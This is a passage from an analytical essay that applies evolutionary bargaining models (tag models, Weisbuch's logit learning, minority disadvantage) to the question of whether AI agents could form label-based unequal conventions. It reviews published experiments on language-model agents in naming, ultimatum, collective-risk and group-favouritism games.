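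O'Connor's writing contains a reply to Watkins and Smead, though her survey does not answer them by name. Real societies have many of the differences in power and group size that make unfair conventions more likely in the models. Differences in information have the same effect. In one model, the group whose members remember more changes its demands less often and tends to do better. In another, the better-connected group tends to do better. She concludes that we should expect unfairness, even if it is not certain in any given case.

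This is a reasonable answer for human societies, where such differences are easy to find. Her lecture slides give the basic result as only that unfairness is possible, and add the claim that it is likely. A working model can show that unfairness is possible, but showing that it is likely requires facts about the population. For AI agents, someone would have to establish whose agents keep longer records, have better fallbacks or share more information, and whether these differences correlate with the labels.

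### Weisbuch's third position

Weisbuch takes a position between these two camps. In his version of the tag model, bargaining strengthens an existing bias but does not create one, because of how his agents learn.

Each agent keeps a score J for each of the three demands, based on its own earnings, and updates all three after every bargain:

new J = (1 − γ) × old J + the payoff just earned from that demand

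The payoffs are the same as in the original game, written as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. γ (gamma) sets how quickly old earnings fade. With γ = 0.05, an agent whose score for Middle is 6 raises it to 6.2 after a successful Middle demand and lowers it to 5.7 after a failed one. The other two scores shrink by 5 percent either way, because the agent earned nothing from demands it did not make.

The agent then chooses its next demand at random, with chances that depend on the scores. For High, the chance is

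P(High) = exp(βJ_High) / [exp(βJ_High) + exp(βJ_Middle) + exp(βJ_Low)]

and the chances of Middle and Low have the same form. Economists call this a logit rule. The number β (beta) sets how strongly the agent favours the demand with the highest score. If the scores for High, Middle and Low are 4, 6 and 5, an agent with β = 2 demands Middle about 87 percent of the time. With β = 0.2, it does so only about 40 percent of the time.

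Weisbuch uses a mean-field approximation to study how the scores change over time. It ignores differences between agents by replacing each agent's earnings with the average. He looks for attractors, the states a population moves towards and stays in. The attractors depend only on the ratio of β to γ, so he holds γ at 0.05 and varies β. The results below are for a population without tags.

| β, with γ = 0.05 | Where the population settles |
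|---|---|
| Below about 0.3 | Disorder, with no strong preference for any demand |
| About 0.3 to 0.57 | Middle is the preferred demand, whatever the start |
| Above about 0.57 | Mostly Middle, mostly Low, or a mixture of High and Low, depending on the start |

Simulations of individual agents give similar results, with the transition at about 0.571. Below that value, a population that is even slightly decisive moves toward the even split, and above it the starting scores determine the outcome.

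The state in which everyone demands Low could not last under the original rule. It can last in Weisbuch's model because agents learn what a demand earns only by making it, and once they settle on Low they rarely try anything else. In the mixed state, some agents keep demanding High and others Low, although no tag distinguishes them.

The outcome also depends on how β has changed over time. When Weisbuch raised β gradually from the disordered state, the population always reached the even split. When he started from the High and Low mixture and lowered β, the inequality lasted until β fell to about 0.571, and then the population jumped to the even split. Raising β again did not bring the mixture back. In this model, temporarily making agents less decisive could permanently undo an unequal state. He reports this experiment only for populations without tags.

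In the version with tags, Weisbuch simulated two groups of 100 agents with β = 2. The neutral group always began with roughly equal scores for the three demands, and he varied the starting scores of the second group. When those scores favoured High, the second group ended up always demanding High and the neutral group always demanded Low. When they favoured Middle, the second group settled on Middle, while the neutral group split between Middle and Low. When they favoured Low, the second group settled on Low, but only some of the neutral group learned to take advantage by demanding High, and the others demanded Middle or Low.

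In the equations, a demand's score grows on average by the chance that the agent makes the demand multiplied by what it then earns. Early leanings matter so much because a demand the agent already favours gains more often, which makes the agent favour it more. The score stops growing when it reaches the demand's payoff divided by γ, which is 14 for High against Low, 10 for Middle against Middle and 6 for Low.

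At β = 2, an agent that has settled on Low departs from it about once in 80,000 bargains, far less often than agents make errors under the original rule. The errors that could slowly undo an unequal convention therefore become extremely rare once agents settle into it.

Weisbuch's disagreement with Axtell and colleagues is partly about the word "emergent". Axtell and colleagues say in a footnote that it means only that a pattern arises from local interactions between agents. Weisbuch answers that their title suggests classes appearing in a previously egalitarian society. The dispute goes beyond the title, because Axtell and colleagues also say they are asking how classes can arise from a classless world without norms.

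Weisbuch and O'Connor may also mean different things by a random start. Without random errors, how often an outcome evolves depends on the share of possible starting populations that lead to it. If every mix of the three demands is equally likely, more than half of the group makes the same demand in three-quarters of cases. If 50 agents each pick a demand at random, this happens in only about 1.5 percent of cases. A random start in O'Connor's sense could therefore already contain the lean that Weisbuch's model requires.

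If Weisbuch is right, agents that start without a bias in a new market will not sort themselves into unequal groups, but a bias that agents bring with them could become permanent. Such a bias could come from their training data, their instructions or the terms that earlier agents accepted.

One model in Chen's experiments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, behaved somewhat similarly. It divided the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies when the agents had generated their own history, but responded strongly when Chen gave it a scripted history in which the two groups were already polarised. The scripted test shows how the model reacts to a bias from outside, but not whether a population of such agents would keep the bias going once their own choices made up the record.

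## Whether AI agents meet at random, and what follows if they do not

In the tag model the computer draws every pair, so agents cannot choose whom they meet. Encounters are also close to anonymous. In the published run, an agent bargained with the other group roughly 110 times before the class split, or about twice with each of its 50 members, too few times to learn much about any one of them. A dark agent that demands 70 therefore changes how its opponent treats every dark agent it meets later. If agents did not generalize from one member to the whole group, no convention between groups could form.

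Deployed AI agents may not meet at random. A purchasing agent may renew a contract with the same supplier's agent every month. A shopping agent may choose its sellers or take whichever ones a platform lists first, and it may drop a negotiation to try elsewhere. These arrangements affect what an agent can know about its counterpart, how often it meets agents with each label, and what it loses by refusing an offer.

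### Repeated partners

LaCroix and O'Connor (2022), in *Power by Association*, changed the matching rule in a version of the tag model. Their agents divide a resource of 10 by demanding 4, 5 or 6. A few members of one group have a better fallback than everyone else if bargaining fails, and under random matching their whole group tends to get better terms. When the agents formed permanent pairs at the start, only the few with the better fallback gained. The others in their group did no better on average than members of the other group.

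Permanent pairs did not make the splits fairer. Even with no powerful agents, fair splits were less common when pairing came early, because large groups settle on equal shares more often than small ones, and a pair is the smallest possible group. But the inequality no longer follows the label. Suppose 50 dark agents each have a permanent light partner, and every pair ends at 70/30, with each agent equally likely to get the larger share. The dark agents' average share would then typically fall within about three percentage points of 50%.

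A short period of random meetings was enough to restore the group effect. In one version, agents met at random for 100 time steps before pairing permanently, or about five encounters per agent in a population of 40. When the powerful agents had a fallback of 4.5, about 90 percent of them ended up demanding 6 from their partners. So did 31 percent of the ordinary members of their group, about twice as many as LaCroix and O'Connor would expect if no one had a better fallback.

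In another version of the model, agents remembered each partner separately. An agent that can remember ten encounters and has met a partner four times fills the other six places with its latest encounters with others of the partner's type. After ten meetings, it judges the partner only on that partner's record. Ordinary members of the group still shared much of the advantage, and in larger populations they did almost as well as the powerful members until the fallback became very high. The label shapes the first few bargains, which can set the terms for later ones.

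Long-term contracts between AI agents would fully protect them from label-based conventions only if each agent met its partner with no expectations about the partner's type. A language-model agent may have such expectations from its training, its instructions or a record of its client's earlier deals, and these would have the same effect as early random meetings.

### Neighbours

Many agents will deal with several partners but not the whole market. Poza, Santos and colleagues (2011), in *Mesoscopic Effects in an Agent-Based Bargaining Model in Regular Lattices*, put 100 tagged agents on a ten-by-ten grid whose edges wrap around. Each agent bargains only with its eight neighbours. All the patterns known from random matching also appeared on the grid, including the 70/30 split by tag.

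About 81 percent of their 10,000 runs settled into one of the familiar patterns across the whole grid. In roughly another 8 percent, the random placement cut some agents off from the rest, and the separate groups settled differently. In most of the remaining runs, adjacent clusters of agents with the same tag kept different customs for dealing among themselves. One cluster might share equally while another stayed fractious. Agents on the border kept switching between the two customs, which stopped either from spreading.

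The grid also produced an unequal custom that did not depend on tags. In an example with 16 agents, same-tag agents could settle into a 70/30 split based on their positions, with agents in one column always demanding 70 from those in the next. This works only if the network of same-tag neighbours has no loop with an odd number of agents, because the roles must alternate around any loop.

These agents replied to the most frequent demand in memory, the rule that had made splits by tag much more common in Poza and colleagues' replication of the original model. The grid results therefore show that a split by tag can survive when agents meet only their neighbours, but not how often it would arise under the original rule. Also, the customs that differed between touching clusters governed dealings between agents with the same tag. If customs between tags can vary in the same way, agents from one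 developer could do well in one industry and badly in another, and a market-wide average would hide the difference.

### Choice, ranking and exit

A light agent in a 70/30 convention gets 30 from dark agents and, if its own group shares equally, 50 from light ones. It would do better to avoid dark agents, but the model does not let it choose its partners. If it could, dark agents would find fewer and fewer opponents willing to accept 30.

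Being able to choose partners helps an agent only if better partners are available. In the run with a divided underclass, the light agents also failed to coordinate with each other. The only payoff a light agent can be sure of from another light agent is the 30 it gets by demanding Low. That is no more than it already gets from dark agents, so refusing to deal with them would gain it little or nothing. Agents also cannot avoid the other label if all the buyers use one developer's agents and all the sellers use another's. In Kamp and Fish's hiring market, badly paid candidates can walk away too, but the unequal wages persist because the next firm offers them the same poor terms.

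A platform that ranks counterparts makes some agents far more visible than others. LaCroix and O'Connor studied unequal visibility, though they did not model platforms. In their model, two groups of 20 each had four powerful agents, and one group's powerful agents interacted twice as often as anyone else. To isolate the effect of being seen, LaCroix and O'Connor had these agents learn from only half of their encounters. The other group again ended up worse off as a whole.

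A marketplace could cause the same imbalance without favoring any label. Suppose it ranks agents by the deals they have closed, and the top places go mostly to one developer's toughest negotiators. Other agents would meet these negotiators often, learn to give way, and then give way to weaker agents with the same label. If the platform also displayed each agent's record, agents could judge a counterpart by its past conduct instead of its label, which could prevent the imbalance. Whether a marketplace resembles random matching therefore depends on its search and ranking rules, and on how much it discloses.

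### A model with a small market share

Even under random matching, members of a smaller group meet outsiders more often than members of a larger one. In a population of 18 majority agents and two minority agents, each minority agent meets the other group nine times as often as each majority agent does. The minority agent's memory of the other group therefore fills nine times as fast, so it adapts sooner.

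Evolutionary biologists call it the Red Queen effect when the faster-adapting species gains and the Red King effect when the slower one does. Adapting slowly can help in the way that throwing the steering wheel out of the window helps a driver in a game of chicken, by forcing the other driver to swerve. In *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, Bruner found a cultural version of the Red King effect in which minorities end up with less because of their relative size, without any prejudice or difference in ability.

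Whether fast adaptation hurts the small group depends on the payoffs. O'Connor (2017), in *The cultural Red King effect*, simulated agents that respond to the demands they remember, as in the tag model, and varied the size of the Low demand. The agents began with no memories and made their first demands at random. The table gives each demand's average payoff against an opponent who picks one of the three demands at random, roughly the kind of opponent an agent faces at the start. The resource is worth 10.

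| Low and High demands | Low earns | Middle earns | High earns | Effect of being the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 and 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 1.8 | Gets the low share more often |
| 4 and 6 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | Gets the low share more often |
| 3 and 7 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 | Gets the low share more often |
| 2 and 8 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 | Gets the high share more often |
| 1 and 9 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 | Gets the high share more often |

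Being in the smaller group is a disadvantage in the first three rows, where Low earns more than High, and an advantage in the last two, where Low earns less. The group that adapts first moves towards whichever demand earns more early on, and the slower group then learns to make the matching demand. The benefit to small groups is much weaker than the harm, because most runs with very unequal demands end in an even split. When the demands were 4.5 and 5.5 and one group was much larger, the larger group was nearly certain to get the high share in some settings. The original 30/50/70 game falls in the third row.

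Several changes, including risk aversion, turned the benefit into a harm. A risk-averse agent values each extra unit of the resource less than the one before. Under O'Connor's formula for risk aversion, an agent facing random demands of 2, 5 or 8 values Low at about 3.3 and High at about 2.2, so Low regains the early advantage. An AI agent instructed to put closing a deal ahead of getting the best price would probably also favor Low.

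O'Connor also had some agents make hostile openings, demanding High whenever they met the other group for the first time. When the majority made up nine-tenths of the population and the demands were 3, 5 and 7, the majority came to demand 7 in about 20 percent of runs with neutral first demands. This rose to about 85 percent as hostile openings became more common. With demands of 2 and 8, hostile openings turned the small group's advantage into a disadvantage, as did a prior custom of the majority opening with High and the minority with Low.

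If a new developer entered a market where agents with established labels already make high demands, its agents would likewise have the most experience of those demands and would adjust to them first. But this holds only if each agent adapts from its own encounters. Suppose a model has a 2 percent share of all agents, and 10,000 bargains take place between random pairs. About 392 of them involve this model and a competitor. If each developer pooled the records of all its agents, both sides would hold the same 392 cross-label records, and the smaller one would no longer learn faster.

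Pooling earnings would not have that effect. Those 392 bargains make up about 99 percent of the small developer's bargains but only about 4 percent of its competitors'. A small developer that tuned its agents to raise their total earnings would therefore have a much stronger reason to adapt to its competitors than they would have to adapt to it. Bruner's result arises for the same reason, since in his model a group changes faster when the other group accounts for more of its payoff.

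The minority disadvantage does not depend on fully random meetings either. O'Connor reports work with Hannah Rubin in which agents bargain only with those they are linked to in a network. Members of the smaller group had more links to the other group on average, and they did worse whenever the Low demand was above 3. They never gained an advantage, because an even split was very likely in the games where they might have gained one.

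There is little human evidence that smaller groups receive less. Mohseni and O'Connor ran 14 trials with 112 participants in all. In the model of Naidu and colleagues, small groups instead have a long-run advantage. The theory therefore doesn't predict in general whether an AI model with a small market share gains or loses. It does give a reason to expect a loss when agents lose little by conceding, they dislike failed deals, and others in the market already treat the newcomer's label badly.

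### Agents that can walk away

An agent that can leave a negotiation for another offer has a better disagreement point, so under the Nash bargaining solution it should get a larger share. If two agents divide 100 and one would get 20 without a deal, the product of their gains, (x − 20) × (100 − x), is largest at x = 60, so the agent with the fallback gets 60 and the other gets 40. Young proved that evolutionary bargaining between two populations settles on this solution in the long run, which agrees with the advantage that Bruner and O'Connor found for the group with the better fallback.

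With only three possible demands, the change is sudden. In the 30/50/70 game, a fallback of 20 raises the tipping share at which dark agents give up their 70 from 2/7 to 2/5. Light agents without a fallback leave the equity norm at 2/5 too, so the two conventions are equally hard to leave. If the dark agents' fallback is above 20 but below 30, the convention that gives them 70 becomes the harder one to undo, and equity is no longer stochastically stable. The tag model's prediction that errors eventually lead back to equal shares therefore depends on roughly equal fallbacks.

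LaCroix and O'Connor give an example of how a fallback changes a single relationship. One player remembers demands of 5, 6, 6 and 6, and the other remembers four demands of 4. Against the demands it remembers, the first player would have earned 16 in total by demanding 4, 5 by demanding 5, and nothing by demanding 6, so it demands 4 permanently.

If the same player has a fallback of 4, the totals are 16, 17 and 16. It now demands 5, and once its opponent has demanded 6 again, all three demands look equally good. If it then happens to choose 6 twice in a row, its opponent's expectations change and the opponent permanently settles for 4. A better fallback helps in this example because the player loses less when a bargain fails and so can risk demanding more, without having to threaten anyone.

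The argument assumes that agents take account of their fallbacks, but not all language models do. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. A rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but in a modified version the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so it should have refused any offer below 40.

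Twelve open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, received a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50. Only R1-Distill, the one model in the set trained specifically to reason, placed its threshold correctly. Two others moved their thresholds part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three showed no clear threshold. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, taking 10 points when it could have had 40. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which fits how people usually behave in the ordinary game better than it fits the payoffs.

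The freedom to leave would give an agent like Qwen3-8B no bargaining power. But all twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and the single success among them suggests that models trained to reason may do better. A client can also write a minimum price into the agent's instructions, so that the fallback affects the bargaining even if the model would otherwise ignore it.

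### Random pairing among language models

The experiments closest to the tag model's matching rule use the naming game. Researchers pair language-model agents at random, and each agent chooses a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. The agents get a reward if their choices match. They remember their recent meetings but don't see what the whole population is doing.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend an experiment of this kind that they published earlier that year in *Science Advances*. Their populations of agents converged on a single name through local meetings alone. Some names won more often than others even though agents tested in isolation had no preference, an effect the researchers call collective bias. Small groups of agents that always used a different name could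 overturn an established convention.

In their critique, Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued that agreement was trivial because the agents kept the last name that had worked and so could be expected to use it again. They also suspected data leakage, meaning that the models' training data described such experiments and the models were reproducing the known result. When Barrie and Törnberg gave a model the instructions, it identified a coordination game, gave repeating a successful move as the best strategy, and predicted rapid agreement.

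Flint Ashery and co-authors reply that repeating a successful name does not explain agreement across a population. Different pairs succeed with different names at first, so the population would stay divided if every agent kept its first successful name. All the models they questioned answered as if they were playing against a single opponent. They also argue that a model following a memorised script would not abandon an established name because of a committed minority. Populations of Llama-3.1-70B even switched from one name to another without any committed agents.

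The reply is convincing against a fixed script, but less so against a milder form of leakage, in which training has taught models a general habit of copying what recent partners did. A population with that habit would reach agreement, and a committed minority could overturn that agreement. For predicting how AI agents will behave, whether the habit carries over to new situations matters more than where it came from, because deployed agents keep what they learned in training.

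Leakage is a more serious problem for bargaining experiments than for naming games. Training data cannot determine which of several equivalent names should win, but the usual results of bargaining games are widely published. Flint Ashery and colleagues mention that when they informally questioned models about the ultimatum game in early 2024, most answered that they had based their choices on the existing literature. A population of language models that divides a resource equally may therefore be repeating a well-known result rather than arriving at a fair convention of its own.

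### How quickly conventions form, and how far they spread

Bin Tareaf also ran the naming game, with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five meetings. Ten of the twelve models usually formed a convention. Six did so by the fiftieth interaction, the earliest point at which his test could detect one. He had kept detailed records for five of these six, and in those the agents matched in each of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list, so they had nothing to negotiate.

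He then gave each agent the names in a different random order. The same five models still converged, again on one shared name, but took 75 to 129 interactions. They had apparently relied on both list position and a shared preference for a particular name. Every model that converged was at least twice as fast as a standard simulation with simple agents, which needed a median of 2,076 interactions.

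Conventions were also harder to overturn in some models than in others. Of the seven models for which Bin Tareaf could estimate a threshold, two abandoned a convention when a committed minority made up 20 percent of the group, and five needed a minority of 30 percent or more. In a comparable experiment, people abandoned a convention when the minority made up between 21 and 25 percent.

Agents in the tag model start from random memories, but agents built on the same language model may start with the same expectations and could settle on a division almost at once. If they all expect an even split, equity would have a very large head start. If training has taught them that one label usually gives way to another, the unequal convention could be complete before the agents learn anything from bargaining. This would be a stronger version of the initial bias in Weisbuch's simulations.

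Such preferences are not inevitable. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for a first choice 2,000 times and found no detectable preference among their ten letters. They then placed 16 agents on fixed networks, each agent with three neighbours, and ran 432 simulations with memories of two, five or ten interactions. The number of letters in use still fell quickly, so the agreement must have come mostly from interaction. The best description of the agents' choices was that they responded to their partners' recent behaviour, much as agents do in the tag model.

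Partners could agree with each other without the whole network agreeing on one letter. In networks with tightly knit neighbourhoods joined by a few links, over 89 percent of late interactions succeeded, yet several letters usually remained in use. A longer memory left more letters in use in every type of network. It also made the clustered networks settle sooner, after about 190 rounds with a memory of ten compared with 926 with a memory of two. In networks without such clusters, a longer memory raised the settling time from 419 rounds to 615.

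Agents that bridged different neighbourhoods coordinated less successfully than others in the same network, because their partners followed different customs. Long memories made this worse by preserving the conflicting experiences. An AI agent that trades across several groups could have the same problem. The tag model does not capture it, because it matches all agents at random from the same pool.

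### What a naming game leaves out

Agents in a naming game have no conflict of interest, because two agents who both say "Q" earn the same as they would by both saying "M". In the bargaining game, each side prefers a different convention, and an agent who gets 30 would rather have 50. Naming-game experiments are therefore good evidence that language-model agents can form conventions through random meetings, but they cannot be used to tell whether the agents would accept a convention that leaves them worse off.

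The two games also require different kinds of coordination. O'Connor distinguishes games in which players succeed by doing the same thing from games in which they must do different things. Players in the naming game need to do the same thing, so they don't need tags. Randomly matched strangers need tags to reach an unequal split because it requires them to do different things. The naming populations had no tags and no roles to assign.

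The results on committed minorities suggest one way out of an unequal convention. In the 70/30 convention, dark agents stop demanding 70 when more than 2/7 of the demands they remember from light agents are for half. If about 30 percent of light agents always insisted on half, and meetings were random, many dark agents would start asking for half too. The other light agents would then have reason to do the same. If the two groups were equal in size, the committed agents would make up only about 15 percent of the population, though they would earn nothing from any dark agent that still demanded 70. If agents were paired permanently, each committed agent could change the terms only with its own partner.

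## Whether AI agents learn from past encounters as the models assume

Each agent in the tag model chooses the best reply to its own record of past demands and does not consider how its demand will affect later bargains. Language-model agents do not have this rule built in. Their behaviour can change through the text they read, records kept between tasks, or further training.

### Context, stored memory and weights

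A language model's context is the text it reads before it replies, which can include its instructions, the messages so far and a list of earlier deals. Adding a deal to that list can change what the agent demands without changing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to text. Two copies of one model can therefore behave differently if they read different histories, much like two agents with different memories in the tag model.

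Stored memory is text that software saves outside the conversation and later copies back into the context. The model processes it like any other text, but it can outlast a task, and a developer can give the same store to many agents. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built a society of language-model agents that harvest a common resource. In each round the agents propose harvesting norms and vote on them, and every agent reads the winning text before the next round. The norm is thus stored in a single sentence, whereas a custom in the tag model exists only as separate memories that happen to agree.

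The same framework has a version with simple agents that copy the strategies of more successful peers, much as in O'Connor's models. The language-model agents instead read how their peers fared and decide what to do, so the result depends on the model's own tendencies and on the prompt.

In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model play many games, scores the results and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring moves more likely. If the score covers a series of rounds, the training reflects how a move affects later rounds.

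| What changes | Does it look beyond the next encounter? | Who shares the change |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of remembered demands (the tag model) | No | Nobody, since each agent has its own counts |
| Text in the context | It can, if the model reasons about later rounds | Only the agent that reads the text |
| Stored memory | It can, for the same reason | One agent or many, depending on which agents read the store |
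| Weights, through reinforcement learning | Yes, if the reward covers several rounds | Every agent built on the model |

### Counting without best reply

Text about past encounters in an agent's context comes closest to the tag model, and some evidence suggests that language models use it in a similar way. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared their agents' choices in the naming game with two simple learning rules. Under fictitious play, of which the tag model's rule is a version, an agent counts what its partners did and plays the best reply to those counts. Under the other rule, it favours whatever has given it the best payoffs so far.

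In their game a match earns 100 points and a mismatch costs 50. If b is the share of remembered partners who chose a letter, fictitious play gives that letter a score of 100b − 50(1 − b). Suppose an agent remembers three meetings, in which it chose M, P and P while its partners chose Y, P and J. Fictitious play scores Y, P and J at zero and every other letter at −50, so the agent would be indifferent among those three. The earnings rule gives P an average of 25, M −50 and untried letters zero, so the agent would choose P.

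Fictitious play predicted the agents' choices better at every memory length, and its advantage was largest when agents remembered only two meetings. The pattern also appeared in models other than the Gemini model that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert used. When they showed 240 of the same histories to two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter in 95.4 percent of cases and GPT-4o mini in 94.2 percent, compared with 10 percent expected by chance.

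However, a naming game cannot distinguish best reply from copying. If most partners say "Q", an agent following either rule will also say "Q". In the bargaining game, by contrast, the best reply to opponents who demand High is Low, while an agent that copied them would demand High and get nothing.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tests best reply more directly. Three open-weight models played repeated games with two actions against an opponent that chose between them with fixed probabilities. The models could see the payoffs and all earlier moves. To find out what a model had inferred about its opponent, the researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical readout, on the model's internal activity.

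The probes recovered fairly accurate estimates of the opponent's behaviour, but the language models used them badly. In about 95 percent of games, a best reply to the estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama 3.1 70B closed only 34.4 percent of the gap between random and optimal play. These language models were much better at the counting part of the tag model's rule than at the best-reply part.

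Their estimates also became less responsive over time. By the tenth round, the models' internal updates were too small, and their agreement with the correct updates had fallen below half its initial level. The probes could decode the opponent's first and most recent moves more easily than those in between. In the tag model, by contrast, every encounter counts equally until it is forgotten. If an agent gives extra weight to its first encounters, an early bias against one label could last longer than the tag model predicts. However, the probes show only that the information is present, and all three probed models are well behind the current frontier.

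Past actions are harder to count in actual negotiations. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, a 2026 paper on repeated negotiation, points out that people and agents can phrase an offer in endless ways, so exact actions rarely repeat and an agent cannot form expectations from their frequencies. The agent also cannot search all possible messages for the best reply. It could still count agreed prices or final shares if its developer records them in a fixed format.

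### Looking ahead

Language-model agents sometimes consider later rounds. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) derives a mathematical model of agents' behaviour partly from their written reasoning, which includes calculations of how many rounds remain. In *SCARCE* (2026), a study of agents in long coding tasks, the prompts made bids the main basis for allocation, but the agents also negotiated. They considered how others would later interpret their decisions, and some proposed a standing arrangement to take turns.

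Two agents could solve the bargaining problem without a tag by taking turns. If they alternate between 70 and 30, they average 50 each and use the whole resource. The tag model's agents cannot do this, because it requires recognising a partner and accepting less now in return for more later. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues more generally that agents who only predict the next move and reply to it should not be expected to reach outcomes that depend on future rewards and punishments. Some of those outcomes are unequal, as in Kamp and Fish's hiring market, so looking ahead does not guarantee fair shares.

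Planning ahead also helps little when agents meet at random. Suppose one light agent in the published 70/30 run demands 50 from a dark agent. It gives up 30 and adds one Middle demand to the dark agent's memory of 20, but changing the dark agent's behaviour would take at least six. In a population of 100, the two will meet again after about 100 periods on average. By then the dark agent will usually have had more than 20 further bargains with light agents and forgotten the refusal, so a light agent that planned carefully would still accept 30. The model's assumption that agents are short-sighted therefore matters less than it seems for a lone agent in a large random market, and much more for agents with regular partners.

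### A default that barely responds to payoffs

An agent might also learn very little from its encounters. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five production models in a collective-risk dilemma. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool holds fewer than 120 units at the end, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a known probability.

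If players care only about average payoffs, the group does best by contributing nothing when the risk is below one half and exactly the target of 120 units, or 20 each if split equally, when it is above one half. When six copies of the same model played together, four of the five models contributed about 20 units per copy at every risk above zero. Human groups had reached the target in half of their games at 90 percent risk and in none at 10 percent.

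Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, which could only reduce their own payoffs and helped nobody. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing at zero risk but its usual share at any higher risk. When the prompt stated that only the player's own final cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped contributing at zero risk but still contributed the full fair share at 10 percent. A very cautious player might also contribute that much at 10 percent risk, so the contributions at zero risk are the clearer sign of a default.

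The models often identified the better strategy but did not play it. When asked separately which strategy would earn more on average, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions barely changed. Sobotka and colleagues found a similar gap between what models infer and what they do.

Huynh and colleagues also placed each model with five scripted partners. The models played the exact best reply in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of those games the best reply was the fair share. When the partners never contributed, the target was out of reach and every contribution was wasted, yet Qwen3-235B contributed about 18 units before the outcome was settled and another 12 afterwards. Some early contributions could be a reasonable way to find out how partners behave, but the later ones could not.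 The prompt did not display the running total, so arithmetic mistakes may explain some of the later contributions.

The models reacted to their partners. For four of them, the type of partner accounted for 69 to 92 percent of the variation in contributions, while the level of risk and its interaction with partner type accounted for at most 5 percent. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 4.5 units when its partners always gave the maximum, close to the best reply of zero. Qwen3-235B, however, gave more when its partners gave nothing.

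If models insisted just as rigidly on even splits when bargaining, they would keep asking for half from opponents who demanded 70. They would earn nothing from those opponents but would not learn to yield, so an unequal convention could not form among them. It is far from clear that models would bargain this way, because Huynh and colleagues studied only one game, and paying one's share towards a common target is a different task from holding out against someone who wants more than half.

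Payoffs could still shape the population through people's choice of models. Huynh and colleagues simulated this by letting agents copy the model used by another agent, with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is how much more the other agent earns. With equal earnings, the chance is one half, and with a difference of 2 units it is about 88 percent. In a population of six, which formed a single group, this process favoured Qwen3-235B, the lowest contributor relative to its partners. At 90 percent risk, groups selected in this way reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent when models were chosen uniformly at random. With 30 agents meeting in random groups, it favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always paid the exact fair share, at moderate and high risk. Imitation of this kind can change a population's behaviour even if no individual model adapts at all.

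### Copying the group

Chen's experiments on arbitrary groups, introduced earlier, are the most extensive evidence on how past encounters change the way agents treat labelled others. The eight agents in a society were copies of one model, and Chen reshuffled the group names, such as Blue and Gold, every time. After each division of points, the agents involved received a written record that included everyone's group. Each agent had about thirty entries after ten rounds.

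The single decisions that followed differed in one respect, such as whether the agent could see its history. The tests covered fifteen OpenAI models, and Chen repeated six of the tests on three Claude models. Favouritism is the gap between the points an agent gives its own group and the points it gives the other group. The label effect is how much favouritism rises when the agent sees the group labels but no history. The history effect is how much more it rises when the agent also sees its history.

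GPT-4.1 mini, whose results appeared earlier, was typical. The label had more effect than history when the agent could keep nothing, and history had more effect when the agent could keep points for itself. The history effect was small in the first task partly because the label already led many models to give nearly everything to their own group, leaving little room for a history effect. When agents could keep points, the history effect was positive for thirteen of the fifteen OpenAI models and reached roughly 3.5 to 8 points for eleven.

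Chen also introduced two newcomers with group labels but no record of dealing with anyone, and GPT-4.1 mini's history increased its favouritism towards the one from its own group by 3.49 points. The tag model depends on this kind of generalisation, in which experience with some members of a group determines how an agent treats the rest. When Chen hid the labels and gave familiar candidates new names, favouritism fell to about zero in fourteen of the fifteen models.

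The effect appeared after little experience. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra reached their maximum after two rounds, although several models were still changing after ten or twenty. In the tag model's published run, the class split took around 110 bargains per agent with the other group. But Chen's agents did not begin neutral. After the initial comparison of models, Chen generated the histories with the costless task, in which a label alone produced strong favouritism in most models, so the behaviour that agents later copied had probably often begun as a response to the label.

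Chen replaced the agents' real histories with scripts to find out what the agents were learning. In one script each group favoured itself, in another everyone split points evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favoured the other group. The table shows the results for six models, with labels hidden so that agents had to recognise candidates from the record. Negative numbers mean the agent favoured the outsider.

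| Model | History effect in live play | Script: groups favour themselves | Script: even splits | Script: own group favours the other | Script: stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.77 | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.75 | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.07 | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.45 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
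| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.08 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

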